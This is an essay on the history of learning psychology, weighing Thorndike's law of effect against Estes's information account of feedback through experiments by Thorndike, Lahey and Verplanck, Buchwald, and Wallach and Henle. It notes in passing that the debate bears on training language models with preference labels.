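# Does Feedback Inform or Reinforce? Experiments With "Right" and "Wrong" When the Learner Has No Incentive

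## The question and the two accounts of feedback

In the psychology of learning, feedback is anything a learner receives after a response that bears on whether the response was good. Feedback clearly changes behaviour, but how it does so is harder to say, even in a single trial. For example, an experimenter shows a person an unfamiliar foreign word with five possible meanings. The person guesses one, and the experimenter says "right". The next day the word comes up again, and the person gives the same answer.

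When a person repeats an answer that was called "right", hearing "right" may have strengthened the connection between the word and the answer, so that the answer now comes more readily, whatever the person remembers or wants. Or the person may have remembered that the answer was correct and chosen it because they wanted to be correct again. Both explanations predict that ordinary learners will repeat the answer, because they hear "right" and also have a use for knowing it. Testing more of them would therefore not distinguish the explanations. An experimenter needs people who know that an answer was right but have nothing to gain by giving it again. The dispute began with animals and word lists, and it now also bears on how developers train language models with preference labels, which record which of two answers a rater judged better.

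### Strengthening and information

The first explanation comes from Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist known for his puzzle-box experiments with animals. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) began his chapter on the laws of behaviour from the premise that if an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. He proposed the law of effect to explain what changes it. According to the passage reproduced in Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect*, a response that is accompanied or closely followed by satisfaction becomes more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely to recur in it. Discomfort weakens the connection. Other things being equal, the connection changes more when the satisfaction or discomfort is greater.

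Hearst (1999) stresses in *After the Puzzle Boxes* that, in Thorndike's law, satisfaction is not part of what the animal learns. It only stamps in a bond between situation and response. The animal does not come to expect food, and a human learner does not need to recall having heard "right". The learner just comes to feel like giving that answer to that word. More generally, the strengthening account holds that an outcome (anything that follows a response, whether "right", "wrong", points, money or silence) automatically makes the response before it more or less likely.

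Thorndike rejected a rival view, which he called "representational". Estes (1967), in *Reinforcement in Human Learning*, developed it into a theory. On a trial with a foreign word, the learner may link the word to the answer, the word to the outcome, and the answer to the outcome. Each link forms because the learner experienced the two things together, and a welcome outcome forms links no better than an unwelcome one. The next day, the word reminds the learner of the earlier answer and its outcome, and the expected outcome influences the choice of answer. In this information account, the learner remembers feedback as a fact about the response, and the fact changes behaviour only when the learner uses it.

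The information account separates learning, which is what gets into memory, from performance, which is what the person then does with it. A repeated answer is performance, so it is decent evidence of learning when the learner wants to be correct and much poorer evidence when the learner does not care. The distinction hardly matters under the law of effect, because the outcome acts directly on the tendency to respond.

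Estes examined the reasons Thorndike gave for his choice. One was that few of Thorndike's subjects, when questioned, reported images of earlier outcomes. Estes gave such reports little weight, and in his own 1966 experiment people recalled the point values paired with various stimuli with considerable accuracy, though with some uncertainty about the exact figure. Thorndike also argued that a skilled athlete's movements follow one another too fast for images to guide them. Estes thought this argument could hardly be tested by experiment.

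The most substantial objection to the information account was Thorndike's finding that "right" changes later answers more than "wrong" does, although a learner ought to remember either word equally well. Estes took his reply from the psychologist Alexander Buchwald. Memory is often partial, and someone who remembers an answer but not its outcome tends to repeat it. This tendency strengthens the effect of "right" and weakens the effect of "wrong", because only a learner who remembers both the answer and the outcome has reason to avoid a wrong answer. The information account therefore predicts the difference Thorndike found, so the finding does not count against it.

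The two accounts can also blend. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, pointed out that a theorist could say that information itself relieves some tension in the learner, which would make learning from information a special case of the law of effect. Atkinson and Wickens (1971), in *Human Memory and the Concept of Reinforcement*, favored the information account but doubted that any experiment could meaningfully separate two such large and varied families of theory. That seems right about the families as a whole, but the plain versions of the two accounts do disagree about whether "right" makes people repeat an answer they have no use for.

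### Three meanings of "no incentive"

Writers on the subject use "no incentive" to mean at least three different things: the learner receives no money for being correct, has no reason to give a correct answer again, or was not told to learn anything. One of these conditions can easily hold without another. A student cramming for an examination earns no money for correct answers but has every reason to repeat them, while a volunteer paid by the hour may have no reason to repeat any.

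Removing payment is the weakest of the three tests because both accounts predict that unpaid learners will repeat answers called "right". On the strengthening account, "right" is itself a satisfier, so it should strengthen an answer even without pay, though by the original law a paid "right" should strengthen it more. On the information account, money adds nothing to the learner's knowledge of which answer was correct, and an unpaid learner who likes being correct will use that knowledge anyway.

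Estes reports that early results on money were mixed. Thorndike and a colleague, Forlano, found that a group paid for correct answers learned somewhat faster than a group that was not. When another colleague, Rock, varied the sum from item to item for the same person, larger sums made no difference. Thorndike concluded that any reward above a threshold triggers the full strengthening reaction. Estes instead thought that the prospect of money makes people attend and rehearse more across the whole list. Atkinson and Wickens added that a high payoff might make a person search memory for longer at the test, but admitted that they had little evidence for this.

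The two accounts make different predictions when the learner has no reason to repeat an answer. Suppose the experimenter explains that the correct meanings will change at random before the next round. If "right" automatically strengthens the answers it follows, the learner should still tend to repeat them. If "right" only informs, the learner may remember which answers were right but will repeat them no more often than answers that drew no comment, just as someone who remembers last week's winning lottery numbers has no reason to play them.

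Each account can explain the result that seems to count against it. Postman observed that people in a laboratory mostly instruct themselves to learn, using whatever cues they find, unless the experimenter explicitly tells them not to. If learners keep repeating answers called "right", this therefore favours the strengthening account only if they believed what the experimenter told them about the next round. If they stop, a defender of strengthening can reply that the bond grew stronger but a deliberate decision to answer differently overrode it. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a learner with no reason to repeat an answer has no particular reason to avoid it either.

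An experimenter can avoid telling people to learn by presenting the task as something else, such as a test of taste, and making the feedback seem incidental. If "right" strengthens a response automatically, it should work as usual whatever the learner thinks the task is for. On the information account, learning may suffer, because the learner has to notice the link between answer and outcome and will probably rehearse it less. Estes described an experiment he ran with Da Polito in which instructions designed to discourage rehearsal badly damaged people's ability to recall the response from the stimulus alone. The instructions had virtually no effect on whether people later recognised the pairs they had studied, so the pairs were still in memory.

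That result makes this condition hard to interpret. Estes warned that when the experimenter disguises the learning task, differences in rehearsal become a major factor. If people happen to rehearse the approved answers more than the others, they will recall them better, and it will look as if the approval strengthened those answers. Extra repetition of "right" answers by people who did not set out to learn therefore fits either account.

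### Counting repetitions

In most of these experiments, the learner goes through a list of items, hears an outcome after each answer, and then goes through the list again. The repetition rate is the share of first-round answers that the learner gives again to the same item. If 50 answers were followed by "right" and the learner repeats 30 of them, the repetition rate for those answers is 60 per cent. This rate is hard to interpret until it is compared with a baseline, the rate expected without any feedback.

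Thorndike calculated his baseline. With five choices and a learner who guesses evenly and afresh each time, the second guess matches the first one time in five, so he took chance to be 20 per cent and counted departures from it. But people do not guess evenly. They have favourite numbers and favourite positions, and some meanings simply look more plausible than others. If a person picks the five answers to an item with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*₅, and the two guesses are independent, the chance of a match is

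*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅²

This sum equals 0.20 only when all five probabilities are equal, and any preference for some answers over others makes it larger. A person who chooses one answer 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 15 per cent of the time will repeat an answer 25 per cent of the time without having learned anything. Giving an answer once may also make it easier to give again, whatever follows it. Thorndike himself came to think that this "sheer occurrence" had some effect.

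This error can hide a weakening effect of "wrong". Suppose learners repeat 23 per cent of the answers that were called "wrong", and the measured baseline is 25 per cent. "Wrong" then made them slightly less likely to repeat an answer, but a comparison with a calculated baseline of 20 per cent would suggest that it had no effect or even strengthened the answer. Postman reports that experimenters who measured the baseline found that "wrong" weakened responses about as much as "right" strengthened them, although Thorndike and his associates found no such weakening even after allowing for favourite answers.

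The effect of feedback is hard to measure because learners interpret whatever the experimenter does. If some answers earn "right", silence after the others seems much like "wrong". Learners can also read meaning into a meaningless signal. Thorndike's group found that people repeated answers more after a click than after "wrong", and argued that the subjects were free to take the click as a reward. Postman thought this argument came dangerously close to begging the question. The safest comparison is with people who hear nothing about any of their answers.

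### Is the law of effect circular?

Even with a sound baseline, it might be impossible to disprove the law of effect. Under the law, satisfiers strengthen responses. If the only way to recognise a satisfier is to see that it strengthened a response, then the law is true by definition and explains nothing. Thorndike had tried to prevent this circularity by defining a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep. But Postman wrote that, in practice, Thorndike and his associates never established independently that "right" satisfied learners or that "wrong" annoyed them. The pairings in these experiments were arbitrary, and a lucky guess was hardly a sign of intelligence, so the learners may have felt little satisfaction or annoyance. Thorndike later proposed an "O.K. reaction", an unknown response of the neurones that confirms a connection.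 This made the circularity worse, because nobody could detect the reaction except by finding that learning had taken place.

In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Meehl answered Postman with a story about a scientist from Mars who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure. The Martian watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings the rat closer to a green wall, twists its body to the right, puts it in a box with knots in the wood, takes it nearer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and leads it to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter. The Martian has therefore discovered that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in a hungry rat, and the experiment could have turned out otherwise.

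The Martian then tries the seeds with other responses that rats can learn, such as pressing levers, pulling chains and rolling marbles, and they work for those too. Meehl called this kind of reinforcer "trans-situational" and used the idea to state two laws. Under the Weak Law of Effect, anything that strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all the others. Under the Strong Law, no response ever gains strength through learning without such a reinforcer. Either law could be false. We find out by experiment what reinforces, and can then use the finding to explain new cases, much as we can explain that a door keeps closing because it has a spring.

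Meehl's argument answers the charge that the law is empty, but it does not decide between the two accounts. The word "right" would probably pass the Martian's test, since it makes people repeat word meanings, line lengths and many other responses. The information account also predicts that it would pass, because people want to be correct about many things. The Weak Law becomes useful when an experimenter keeps the word and the response the same and removes only the learner's reason to repeat. If "right" then stops working, the law has an exception for cases where the learner has no use for the answer. Meehl accepted exceptions as long as one could say what kind of case they were, and this one would meet that condition. The information account predicts this exception, but a believer in automatic strengthening would have to explain it away.

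## Thorndike's "right" and "wrong" experiments

Around 1930, after many years of mostly educational work, Thorndike returned to the psychology of learning. According to Hearst, Thorndike doubted two of his own earlier claims and set out to test them. The first, which he called the law of exercise, was that repeating a response is enough to strengthen it. The second was that an annoying outcome weakens a response as much as a satisfying one strengthens it.

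Thorndike tested the effect of repetition by asking blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often at first did not become more common, and their lines mostly did not become more uniform. People who were told the actual length of each line did improve. Thorndike concluded that repetition does little by itself and matters mainly because a response has to occur before an outcome can act on it. He therefore had to explain learning almost entirely by the outcomes of responses.

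### The Spanish vocabulary task

Thorndike's most frequently cited comparison of "right" and "wrong" was a vocabulary test. Lahey and Verplanck (1970) describe the procedure in *Contiguity and reinforcement factors in multiple-choice verbal learning*. Each of the 200 items had one Spanish word and five English words. The learner picked the English word that seemed to be the translation, and the experimenter said "right" or "wrong". The learner went through the list again about a day later.

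The "right" answers were the real translations, so a learner who got an item right in the first round might already have known the word. Thorndike left those items out. For every answer that a learner first gave to an item in the second, third or fourth round, he checked whether the learner gave it again in the next round. This method excludes a good deal of data. If a learner answers A, B, A, A, A over five rounds, none of the repetitions counts, because A was no longer new by the third round.

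Learners repeated answers more often after "right" than after "wrong". After "wrong" they repeated about 20 per cent of them, which was the baseline Thorndike had calculated. He took this to mean that "right" had strengthened the connection between the Spanish word and the answer, and that "wrong" had no effect on it.

Other experiments gave similar results. In some, people went through very long lists of words and answered each with a number or another word. Thorndike also returned to experiments with young chicks, which could choose among three alleys. One alley led to a minute in a large compartment with grain and other chicks, and the other two led to 30 seconds alone in a small space. The chicks came to choose the rewarded alley more often, but confinement seemed to have little effect on later choices. His son Robert, who ran many of these trials, recalled that after confinement a chick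 was often reluctant to enter any alley. Thorndike did not count those trials, so he discarded some of the best evidence that confinement had an effect.

Thorndike withdrew half of the law of effect because of these results. He still held that a satisfying outcome strengthened a connection, but thought an annoying one helped only indirectly, if at all. It might make behaviour more variable, so that a better response could occur and be rewarded.

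Some versions of the vocabulary task also paid the learner. In *The influence of increase and decrease of the amount of reward*, Forlano and a colleague report an experiment in which each right choice earned between 0.1 and 0.8 cent, and the experimenter still said "right" or "wrong" every time. Raising the payment to 0.4 cent improved learning, but raising it further to 0.8 cent did not bring the same benefit.

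These learners had a reason to use the feedback whether or not they received money, so the high repetition rate after "right" fits both accounts. Thorndike's case for automatic strengthening therefore had to rest on the weak effect of "wrong".

### Was "wrong" really so weak?

The comparison favoured "right" from the start, because a repetition rate with a baseline of 20 per cent can rise by 80 percentage points but fall by only 20. A learner who remembered everything and wanted to be correct would repeat every answer that drew "right" and none that drew "wrong". "Right" would then appear to have the larger effect, although the learner had remembered and used both words perfectly.

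The psychologist J. M. Stephens, whose experiments Postman reviews, found a limit of this kind. When he separated answers by their initial strength, "wrong" markedly and dependably weakened the strong answers, which had appeared early and persisted, but not the initially weak ones. "Right" strengthened the weak answers a good deal but the strong ones only a little. Most answers in a vocabulary test of unfamiliar words are weak, so Thorndike's task was likely to make "right" look powerful and "wrong" look feeble.

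Stephens also suspected that any event after an answer, even a meaningless one, makes the answer more likely to recur, and that this could hide the weakening effect of "wrong". So he compared the two words with a meaningless flash of light or nonsense syllable. Relative to these, "right" and "wrong" had directly opposite effects. Another experimenter, Jones, found that it made little difference how learners found out they were wrong, so this part of Stephens's explanation is less secure than his point about initial strength.

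Hearst raises a different objection, that the two words are not equally informative. A learner who hears "right" knows which of the five meanings is correct, while one who hears "wrong" still has four to choose from. This matters a great deal for how quickly someone learns the vocabulary. It matters less for the repetition rate, because a learner who hears "wrong" still knows not to give the same answer again.

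The two words also differ in how often people hear them. A learner who guesses among five meanings for each of 200 words hears "wrong" roughly 160 times and "right" 40 times in the first round. Postman suggested that "right" stands out because it is rarer, while each "wrong" is one more in a long, uniform series. An experimenter named Dand made the numbers of right and wrong alternatives equal and found that "wrong" then definitely weakened answers. Thorndike assumed that learners should remember the two words equally well. If they remember a rare "right" better than a common "wrong", that assumption was mistaken, at least for his task.

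J. W. Tilton, an educational psychologist, tested the calculated baseline directly. He ran a multiple-choice task with 50 nonsense syllables and included a group who were told neither "right" nor "wrong". According to Lahey and Verplanck, this group repeated their answers slightly more often than chance. Compared with them, a single "wrong" reduced the number of incorrect answers in the next round by about 11 per cent. Tilton concluded that "wrong" weakened answers, but only slightly. This correction to Thorndike remained modest until researchers tried shorter lists and shorter gaps between rounds.

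### People who heard nothing

Lahey and Verplanck tested 48 undergraduates at the University of Tennessee who reportedly knew no German. Each item paired a German word beginning with F with five English words, none of which was its translation. The experimenters picked the "right" answers at random, so knowing German could not help. Students went through a list of either 15 or 50 items five times, either in immediate succession or once a day. In each of the four resulting groups, half of the students heard "right" or "wrong" after every answer and half heard nothing, so there were only six people in each condition.

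After "wrong", the repetition rate stayed within five percentage points of 20 per cent in every group, as Thorndike had reported. The rate was higher after "right", and highest among the students who heard nothing. Their rates exceeded those after "wrong" by 26 to 55 points, which puts them at very roughly 45 to 75 per cent. Lahey and Verplanck also counted every repetition, including those that Thorndike's method ignored, and the students who heard nothing still repeated at least as many answers in every round as the others repeated after "right". They found the same ordering in Tilton's published figures, where nobody had discussed it.

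Compared with silence, "wrong" was very effective. It cut repetition from a much higher level to chance, but Thorndike missed this because he assumed that students who heard nothing would repeat their answers only at chance. The number of items and the time between rounds mainly affected the silent groups. These students repeated more of their answers when the next round followed immediately than when it came a day later, while the rates after "right" and "wrong" barely changed. Thorndike and Tilton had both used long lists with a day between rounds, and Lahey and Verplanck thought that this explained why Tilton had found "wrong" so weak.

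The result for "right" is more surprising, because a word that is supposed to strengthen an answer seemed to make people less likely to repeat it. Lahey and Verplanck concluded that choosing an answer is enough to make the same choice more likely next time, and that "right" reduces this tendency. Thorndike might have replied, as he did about meaningless clicks, that learners who hear nothing privately reward themselves. But to explain these rates, the private reward would have to strengthen an answer more than hearing "right" does.

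Choosing an answer also may not have strengthened anything. The experimenter asked these students which of five English words they thought was the correct translation. If nothing changed their minds between rounds, the word that looked likeliest on the first would still look likeliest on the second, which could explain their high repetition rate. And because Lahey and Verplanck compared different people, the silent groups may have approached the task differently from the groups that heard "right" and "wrong". Within the feedback groups, where the same people heard both words, "right" led to more repetition than "wrong", as usual.

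### Remembering the answer but not the outcome

Estes pointed out that Thorndike equated recall with having an image. People know the date of their birthday without picturing a calendar, so Thorndike's arguments from the lack of reported images and from the speed of athletes have little force against the information account. His remaining argument is that "wrong" has a weak effect, and Buchwald's reply to it is worth working through with numbers.

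In Buchwald's view, someone who sees the Spanish word again may recall both the answer and the outcome, only the answer, or neither. Recalling only the outcome doesn't help, because the learner knows that some answer was wrong but not which one. In an invented example, a learner recalls the earlier answer with probability 0.5 and, if so, also recalls the outcome with probability 0.5. A learner who recalls both always repeats a right answer and never repeats a wrong one. A learner who recalls only the answer repeats it with probability 0.6, perhaps because it comes to mind first. A learner who recalls neither guesses, and repeats the earlier answer by chance with probability 0.2.

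The learner therefore has a 0.25 chance of recalling both the answer and the outcome, a 0.25 chance of recalling only the answer, and a 0.50 chance of having forgotten the answer. After silence there is no outcome to recall, so a learner who remembers the answer always recalls it alone.

| What followed the answer | Learner recalls answer and outcome | Learner recalls answer only | Learner has forgotten the answer | Repetition rate |
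|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Right" | 0.25 × 1 | 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.50 × 0.2 | 0.50 |
| "Wrong" | 0.25 × 0 | 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.50 × 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Silence | none | 0.50 × 0.6 | 0.50 × 0.2 | 0.40 |

In this example, no outcome strengthens or weakens any connection. The learner remembers "right" and "wrong" equally well and uses each sensibly. But Thorndike would have compared the repetition rates with 0.20, so "right" would have seemed to raise repetition by 30 points and "wrong" by 5. He could easily have concluded that "right" strengthens a connection and "wrong" does nothing.

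Against silence the picture changes. "Right" now raises repetition by 10 points, and "wrong" lowers it by 15. To see why, let *a* be the probability of recalling the answer, *o* the probability of also recalling the outcome, and *r* the probability of repeating an answer whose outcome the learner does not recall. Then

rate after "right" − rate after silence = *a* × *o* × (1 − *r*)

rate after silence − rate after "wrong" = *a* × *o* × *r*

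The two effects are equal when *r* is one half. If people repeat half-remembered answers more than half the time, "wrong" has the larger effect. On this model, much of Thorndike's asymmetry comes from his baseline, and a fairer baseline could remove the asymmetry or even reverse it.

The model still does not explain why the students in Lahey and Verplanck's silence group repeated more than anyone else. The difference between "right" and silence, *a* × *o* × (1 − *r*), can shrink to zero but cannot become negative. People told "right" can repeat less than people told nothing only if the two groups differ in how well they remember their answers or in what they do when they can't remember.

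Students who heard "right" and "wrong" had more to take in on each item, so they may have remembered fewer of their answers than students in the silent groups. But they also had less reason to repeat an answer whose outcome they had forgotten. About four in five first-round answers drew "wrong", so a student who remembered choosing an answer but not what followed had no reason to think it more likely to be correct than any of the other four. A student in a silent group had heard nothing against the answer and could readily give it again.

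This second difference would be enough to produce the order that Lahey and Verplanck found. Suppose the probabilities of recall are the same as before, but students who hear nothing repeat 90 per cent of the answers they recall, while students in the feedback groups repeat only 40 per cent of the recalled answers whose outcomes they have forgotten. The repetition rates are then 0.55 after silence, 0.45 after "right" and 0.20, exactly chance, after "wrong". These figures are invented, and Lahey and Verplanck did not test this explanation, but an experimenter could test it by asking people in both groups to recall their earlier answers before choosing again.

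### Hearing "right" a round late

Buchwald's analysis also led him to an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. If the trouble with "wrong" is that people forget it, an experimenter can help by saying it later, when the learner needs it. Under the law of effect, a long delay should make "right" and "wrong" much less effective, because an outcome acts on the connection the learner has just used.

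Estes describes an experiment in which Buchwald had college students go through lists of common English words twice, answering each word with a digit. For some words, the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" immediately after the first answer, as is usual. For others, the experimenter said nothing until the word appeared a second time, then immediately said "right" or "wrong" about the earlier answer before the student responded again.

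Late feedback worked better than immediate feedback. Students repeated slightly more answers after a late "right" and avoided considerably more after a late "wrong". A follow-up experiment with some changes in procedure gave the same two results, with a larger advantage for the late "right".

The invented figures from the vocabulary example show the same pattern. With late feedback, students don't need to remember the outcome, so every student who recalls an answer knows whether to repeat it. The repetition rate after "right" rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and the rate after "wrong" falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The change is larger for "wrong" because students had been mistakenly repeating wrong answers when they remembered the answer but not the outcome.

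A defender of strengthening could say that the word silently brings the old answer to mind, and that "right" then strengthens it. But the effect of "right" would then depend on whether the student remembers the answer, which is much of what the information account claims. The experiment still does not rule out a small strengthening effect alongside memory. These students were told to learn the responses and, like Thorndike's, had good reason to repeat a right answer. To remove that reason, an experimenter has to change what the learner thinks the task is, as Wallach and Henle did by presenting it as a test of extrasensory perception.

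### Belongingness and the spread of effect

Some of Thorndike's own results were hard to reconcile with an automatic law. In one procedure, the experimenter interrupted a learner working through a list and handed over some money with a remark such as "This is a bonus for faithful work". The money came just after a response, as rewards in these experiments normally did, but it had little or no effect on whether the learner repeated that response. Thorndike explained this by "belongingness", the idea that a reward strengthens a connection much more if the learner sees the reward as belonging to the response.

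He used the same word for a fact about memory that has nothing to do with rewards. After people read a list of letters paired with digits, a letter reminds them of its own digit, but a digit is much less likely to remind them of the letter that came next. People mostly link two things in memory when they took them to go together, and closeness in time is evidently not enough.

Estes thought, with good reason, that belongingness brought Thorndike close to contradicting himself. If "right" acts on a connection whether or not the learner understands what it refers to, then a bonus given at the same moment should act on it too. On the information account, it is unsurprising that the bonus had no such effect, because a bonus for faithful work gives the learner no information about the answer to the last item.

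Thorndike nevertheless believed he had seen rewards act without the learner's understanding. In one experiment he asked people which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever a person chose the card with a small inkblot. He excluded everyone who caught on to the blot. The remaining people insisted that they were judging only by length, yet they chose the card with the blot more and more often. The improvement must have come from the blot, but the claim that these people had not noticed it rests on what they said afterwards. Hearst notes that present-day researchers seriously question many such demonstrations because it is hard to establish what a person was aware of.

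Thorndike considered his most significant finding to be what he called the spread of effect. People heard a list of words and guessed a number from 1 to 10 for each. The experimenter said "right" after, say, the fifth guess and "wrong" after the guesses around it. When people heard the list again, they repeated a wrong guess more often the closer it had been in the list to the "right" one, whether it came before or after. Thorndike argued that no one has a logical reason to prefer one wrong answer to another because of its place in a list, so "right" must have automatically strengthened nearby connections.

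A large literature followed, much of it about baselines and other artefacts. Estes concluded from it that a real effect remained, though smaller and less widespread than Thorndike had supposed. To explain the effect, Estes proposed that people learn to associate reward with a part of the list as well as with a particular word. When they reach that part again, they half expect a reward, which makes them readier to give whatever answers they remember. Thorndike had considered a similar explanation and believed he could rule it out.

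Hearst reports that the evidence now supports a spread to the wrong guesses just after the "right" one, but not to those before it. This is awkward for Thorndike because the law of effect is about responses that a person has already made when the outcome arrives, which include the guesses before "right" but not those after it.

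## Wallach and Henle: "right" and "wrong" in a test of extrasensory perception

Thorndike found the spread of effect in people who were trying to learn a list. In 1941 the psychologists Hans Wallach and Mary Henle kept his procedure but gave people a different purpose. If the effect is automatic, the change in purpose should make no difference.

### The 1941 experiment

As Postman describes it, the subjects answered words with numbers and heard "right" or "wrong", much as in Thorndike's lists. But Wallach and Henle told them the experiment was about extrasensory perception, the supposed ability to know things without the senses. They also said that a number called right on one trial might or might not be right on later ones.

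Someone who believed this would try to sense the number again each time. If they said 7 and heard "right", they knew they had guessed correctly, but they had learned nothing about what to say when the word came up again. So they had no reason to repeat a correct answer or learn the list.

Postman wrote that the instructions made the rewards irrelevant to the subject's task, but they were irrelevant only to later rounds. After each guess, people learned from "right" that they had just succeeded, which was what they wanted to know. Thorndike had explained the failure of his "bonus for faithful work" by saying that the money did not belong to the answer before it. That explanation does not work here, because "right" plainly referred to the number the person had just given.

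Wallach and Henle's subjects repeated right numbers no more often than wrong ones. They also repeated wrong numbers much less than Thorndike's subjects had. Thorndike expected people to repeat even their wrong answers fairly often, because he thought that giving an answer strengthened it more than "wrong" could weaken it. Wallach and Henle's subjects repeated wrong guesses close to a "right" no more often than those farther away, so there was no spread of effect. Wallach and Henle concluded that "with the learning motive eliminated no automatic effect of reward seems demonstrable".

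Comparing right and wrong numbers avoids the problem with Thorndike's calculated baseline, because both kinds of answer came from the same people doing the same task. But the experiment found no difference, and the strength of that evidence depends on how small a difference it could have detected. Postman gives neither the number of subjects nor their repetition rates. Suppose 20 people each heard "right" ten times and chance was 10 per cent. Luck alone could easily move the repetition rate for those 200 answers by about four percentage points in either direction. An experiment of that size would detect a large effect of "right" but could miss one of two or three points.

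The information account predicts the low repetition of wrong numbers as well as the lack of an advantage for right ones. In Buchwald's analysis, people who are trying to learn repeat some wrong answers because they remember the answer and forget the outcome. Wallach and Henle had suggested something similar. According to Postman, they were the first to propose that Thorndike crowded his items together so much that people remembered their wrong answers badly, and that this contributed to their tendency to repeat them. In the test of extrasensory perception, bad memory would do no such harm, because nobody had a reason to consult memory at all. If *a* is the probability of recalling the earlier number and *c* is the probability of hitting on it by chance, a person who ignores what they recall repeats the number at the rate

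*a* × *c* + (1 − *a*) × *c* = *c*

The rate is the same after "right" and "wrong", however much the person remembers.

### Why the spread of effect disappeared

Other experimenters of the period found a more ordinary explanation than automatic strengthening for at least part of the spread. This explanation also accounts for why Wallach and Henle did not find the spread.

People who call out a long series of numbers fall into habits, such as often saying 3 after 7. If 7 was right for one word and the person remembers this, they will say 7 again in the next round and then, out of habit, 3. The experimenter records a repeated wrong guess just after a "right" one, although "right" did not reinforce the 3.

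Jenkins and Sheffield checked this by separating the cases in which people repeated the right answer from those in which they did not. The usual gradient appeared only when people repeated the right answer. In those cases they also repeated many of the errors near it, while in the others they repeated few of those errors.

Another experimenter, Zirkle, changed the order of the wrong items around a right one between rounds. He found no spread when he counted how often people repeated a number for the same word, but he did find it when he counted how often they repeated a number at the same place in the list, whatever the word. The spread could not have come from a stronger connection between a word and a number, because the number had stayed in its place while the word had moved.

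Postman warned that guessing habits do not disprove an automatic spread, since both could operate in the same experiment. Wallach and Henle's subjects did not especially repeat the right numbers, so they did not set off these habits as Thorndike's learners did. Any automatic spread should then have appeared on its own, but Wallach and Henle found none.

### The 1942 change of instructions

"Right" might have failed in the 1941 experiment for a simple reason, such as a list that was too long or too fast for anyone to retain. In 1942 Wallach and Henle reported what happened when they told subjects that the right answers would no longer vary at random, so a number called right would now be worth giving again. Postman reports a highly significant increase in the number of right answers that people repeated.

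So people could use "right" in this kind of task, and whether they did depended on whether they expected it to help. This is hard to reconcile with Thorndike's later account of the "O.K. reaction", the hypothetical response of the neurones that confirms a connection. In Postman's summary, the reaction needed no particular motive and strengthened even connections that were "wrong, irrelevant, and useless". A right number in the test of extrasensory perception was a useless connection of this kind.

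Postman does not say when the instructions changed, and what else we can conclude from the change depends on that timing. If people heard the new instructions after the experimenter had called their numbers right, they must already have remembered those numbers without using them. If they heard the instructions before, they may only then have started to pay attention to the outcomes and rehearse the right numbers, so the instructions would have changed what they learned as well as how they used it.

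The first possibility would closely resemble latent learning, which Blodgett demonstrated in rats in 1929. The rats wandered through a maze for several trials without finding food. When food then appeared at the end, they improved far more than rats usually did after a single reward, so they had apparently learned the maze earlier without showing it. Experimenters confirmed this several times, although Postman notes that a recent repetition had failed. A change of instructions can give people a reason to use what they know, as the food did for the rats.

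### Suppression, inattention and satisfaction

A defender of strengthening can argue that "right" did strengthen responses in the 1941 experiment, but that people suppressed them. This argument had a precedent in work on rats. Postman describes experiments in which punished rats pressed a lever less often for a while, then pressed it again when circumstances improved. The experimenters inferred that punishment had suppressed the response without weakening it.

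The 1942 result does not rule out suppression, because people would stop holding the numbers back once they heard that right answers would stay right. But the rats had a reason to hold back, because they had been punished. For Wallach and Henle's subjects, the most likely reason is the common belief that a random sequence is unlikely to repeat itself. Someone who believed this might avoid 7 after it had been right.

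Even then, the avoidance would have to cancel the strengthening almost exactly, because people repeated right numbers about as often as wrong ones. To avoid right numbers in particular, people would also have to remember which ones they were, so the defender would be relying on memory for the outcome, as the information account does.

A more plausible objection is that people who could not use the outcomes may have barely listened to them. Even an automatic process presumably cannot act on a word that nobody takes in. The 1942 result answers this objection only if the instructions changed after the outcomes, because people cannot later use a "right" they never registered. Postman reports that distracting people did not seem to affect the spread of effect, which is some independent evidence against the objection. If the story about extrasensory perception had merely drawn attention away from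 the list, the spread should have survived. But distraction differs from lack of interest, since a distracted learner may still listen for "right".

Another possibility is that "right" gave these people no satisfaction. Postman raised this doubt about Thorndike's own learners, but it seems weaker here, because a hit in a test of extrasensory perception might suggest an unusual gift. People who took the test seriously were trying to score hits, which makes "right" a satisfier by Thorndike's definition, although any sceptics may not have cared.

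This objection also weakens the law of effect considerably. "Right" works with many other responses, so by Meehl's Weak Law it should work with these numbers too. To claim that it gave no satisfaction in this one task, a defender of the law needs evidence of how people felt about it. If the only evidence is that they did not repeat their answers, the argument is circular again. The 1942 result shows that "right" can be effective with this material. The change of instructions certainly made the word more useful, but the result does not show that it made the word more pleasant to hear.

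### How the result stood in the 1940s

Wallach and Henle's finding conflicted with some existing evidence. Postman cites several studies, by Thorndike and others, in which a person or an animal pursuing one goal received an unrelated reward, which still strengthened the response that led to it. Thorndike took such results to mean that rewards act mechanically.

Postman's explanation was that the subject may disagree with the experimenter about what is irrelevant. People may take any reward as a clue to what they should do unless someone tells them otherwise, as Wallach and Henle did. On this reading, the earlier rewards worked because people took them as information, and the findings do not conflict.

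Postman accepted that Wallach and Henle had clearly shown that a change in attitude can resist the "mechanical" impact of a reward, but he thought the issue of information versus effect remained unsettled. Experimenters had not been able to prove that a reward gives no information, because a person may find a meaning in it that nobody intended. This is a good reason to distrust experiments in which a supposedly uninformative reward increases repetition, but it is a weaker objection to Wallach and Henle's experiment. Their subjects did not repeat the right numbers more often, as they would have if they had secretly treated "right" as a clue to the next round.

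Postman's phrase also leaves room for a mechanical impact that attitude merely resists. The theory of Clark Hull, then the leading advocate of a law of effect, offers the best way of filling that room. Hull distinguished the strength of a habit from the readiness to act on it. Setting aside inhibition, he held that

readiness to respond = habit strength × drive

where drive is the strength of the current motive, such as hunger. Hull's law was mainly about biological needs, but the same reasoning can apply to a list of numbers. "Right" could strengthen the habit of answering a word with 7, and the habit would stay invisible as long as the person had no motive to repeat correct answers. New instructions would supply the motive and the habit would appear. This explains the results of both 1941 and 1942 without any deliberate suppression.

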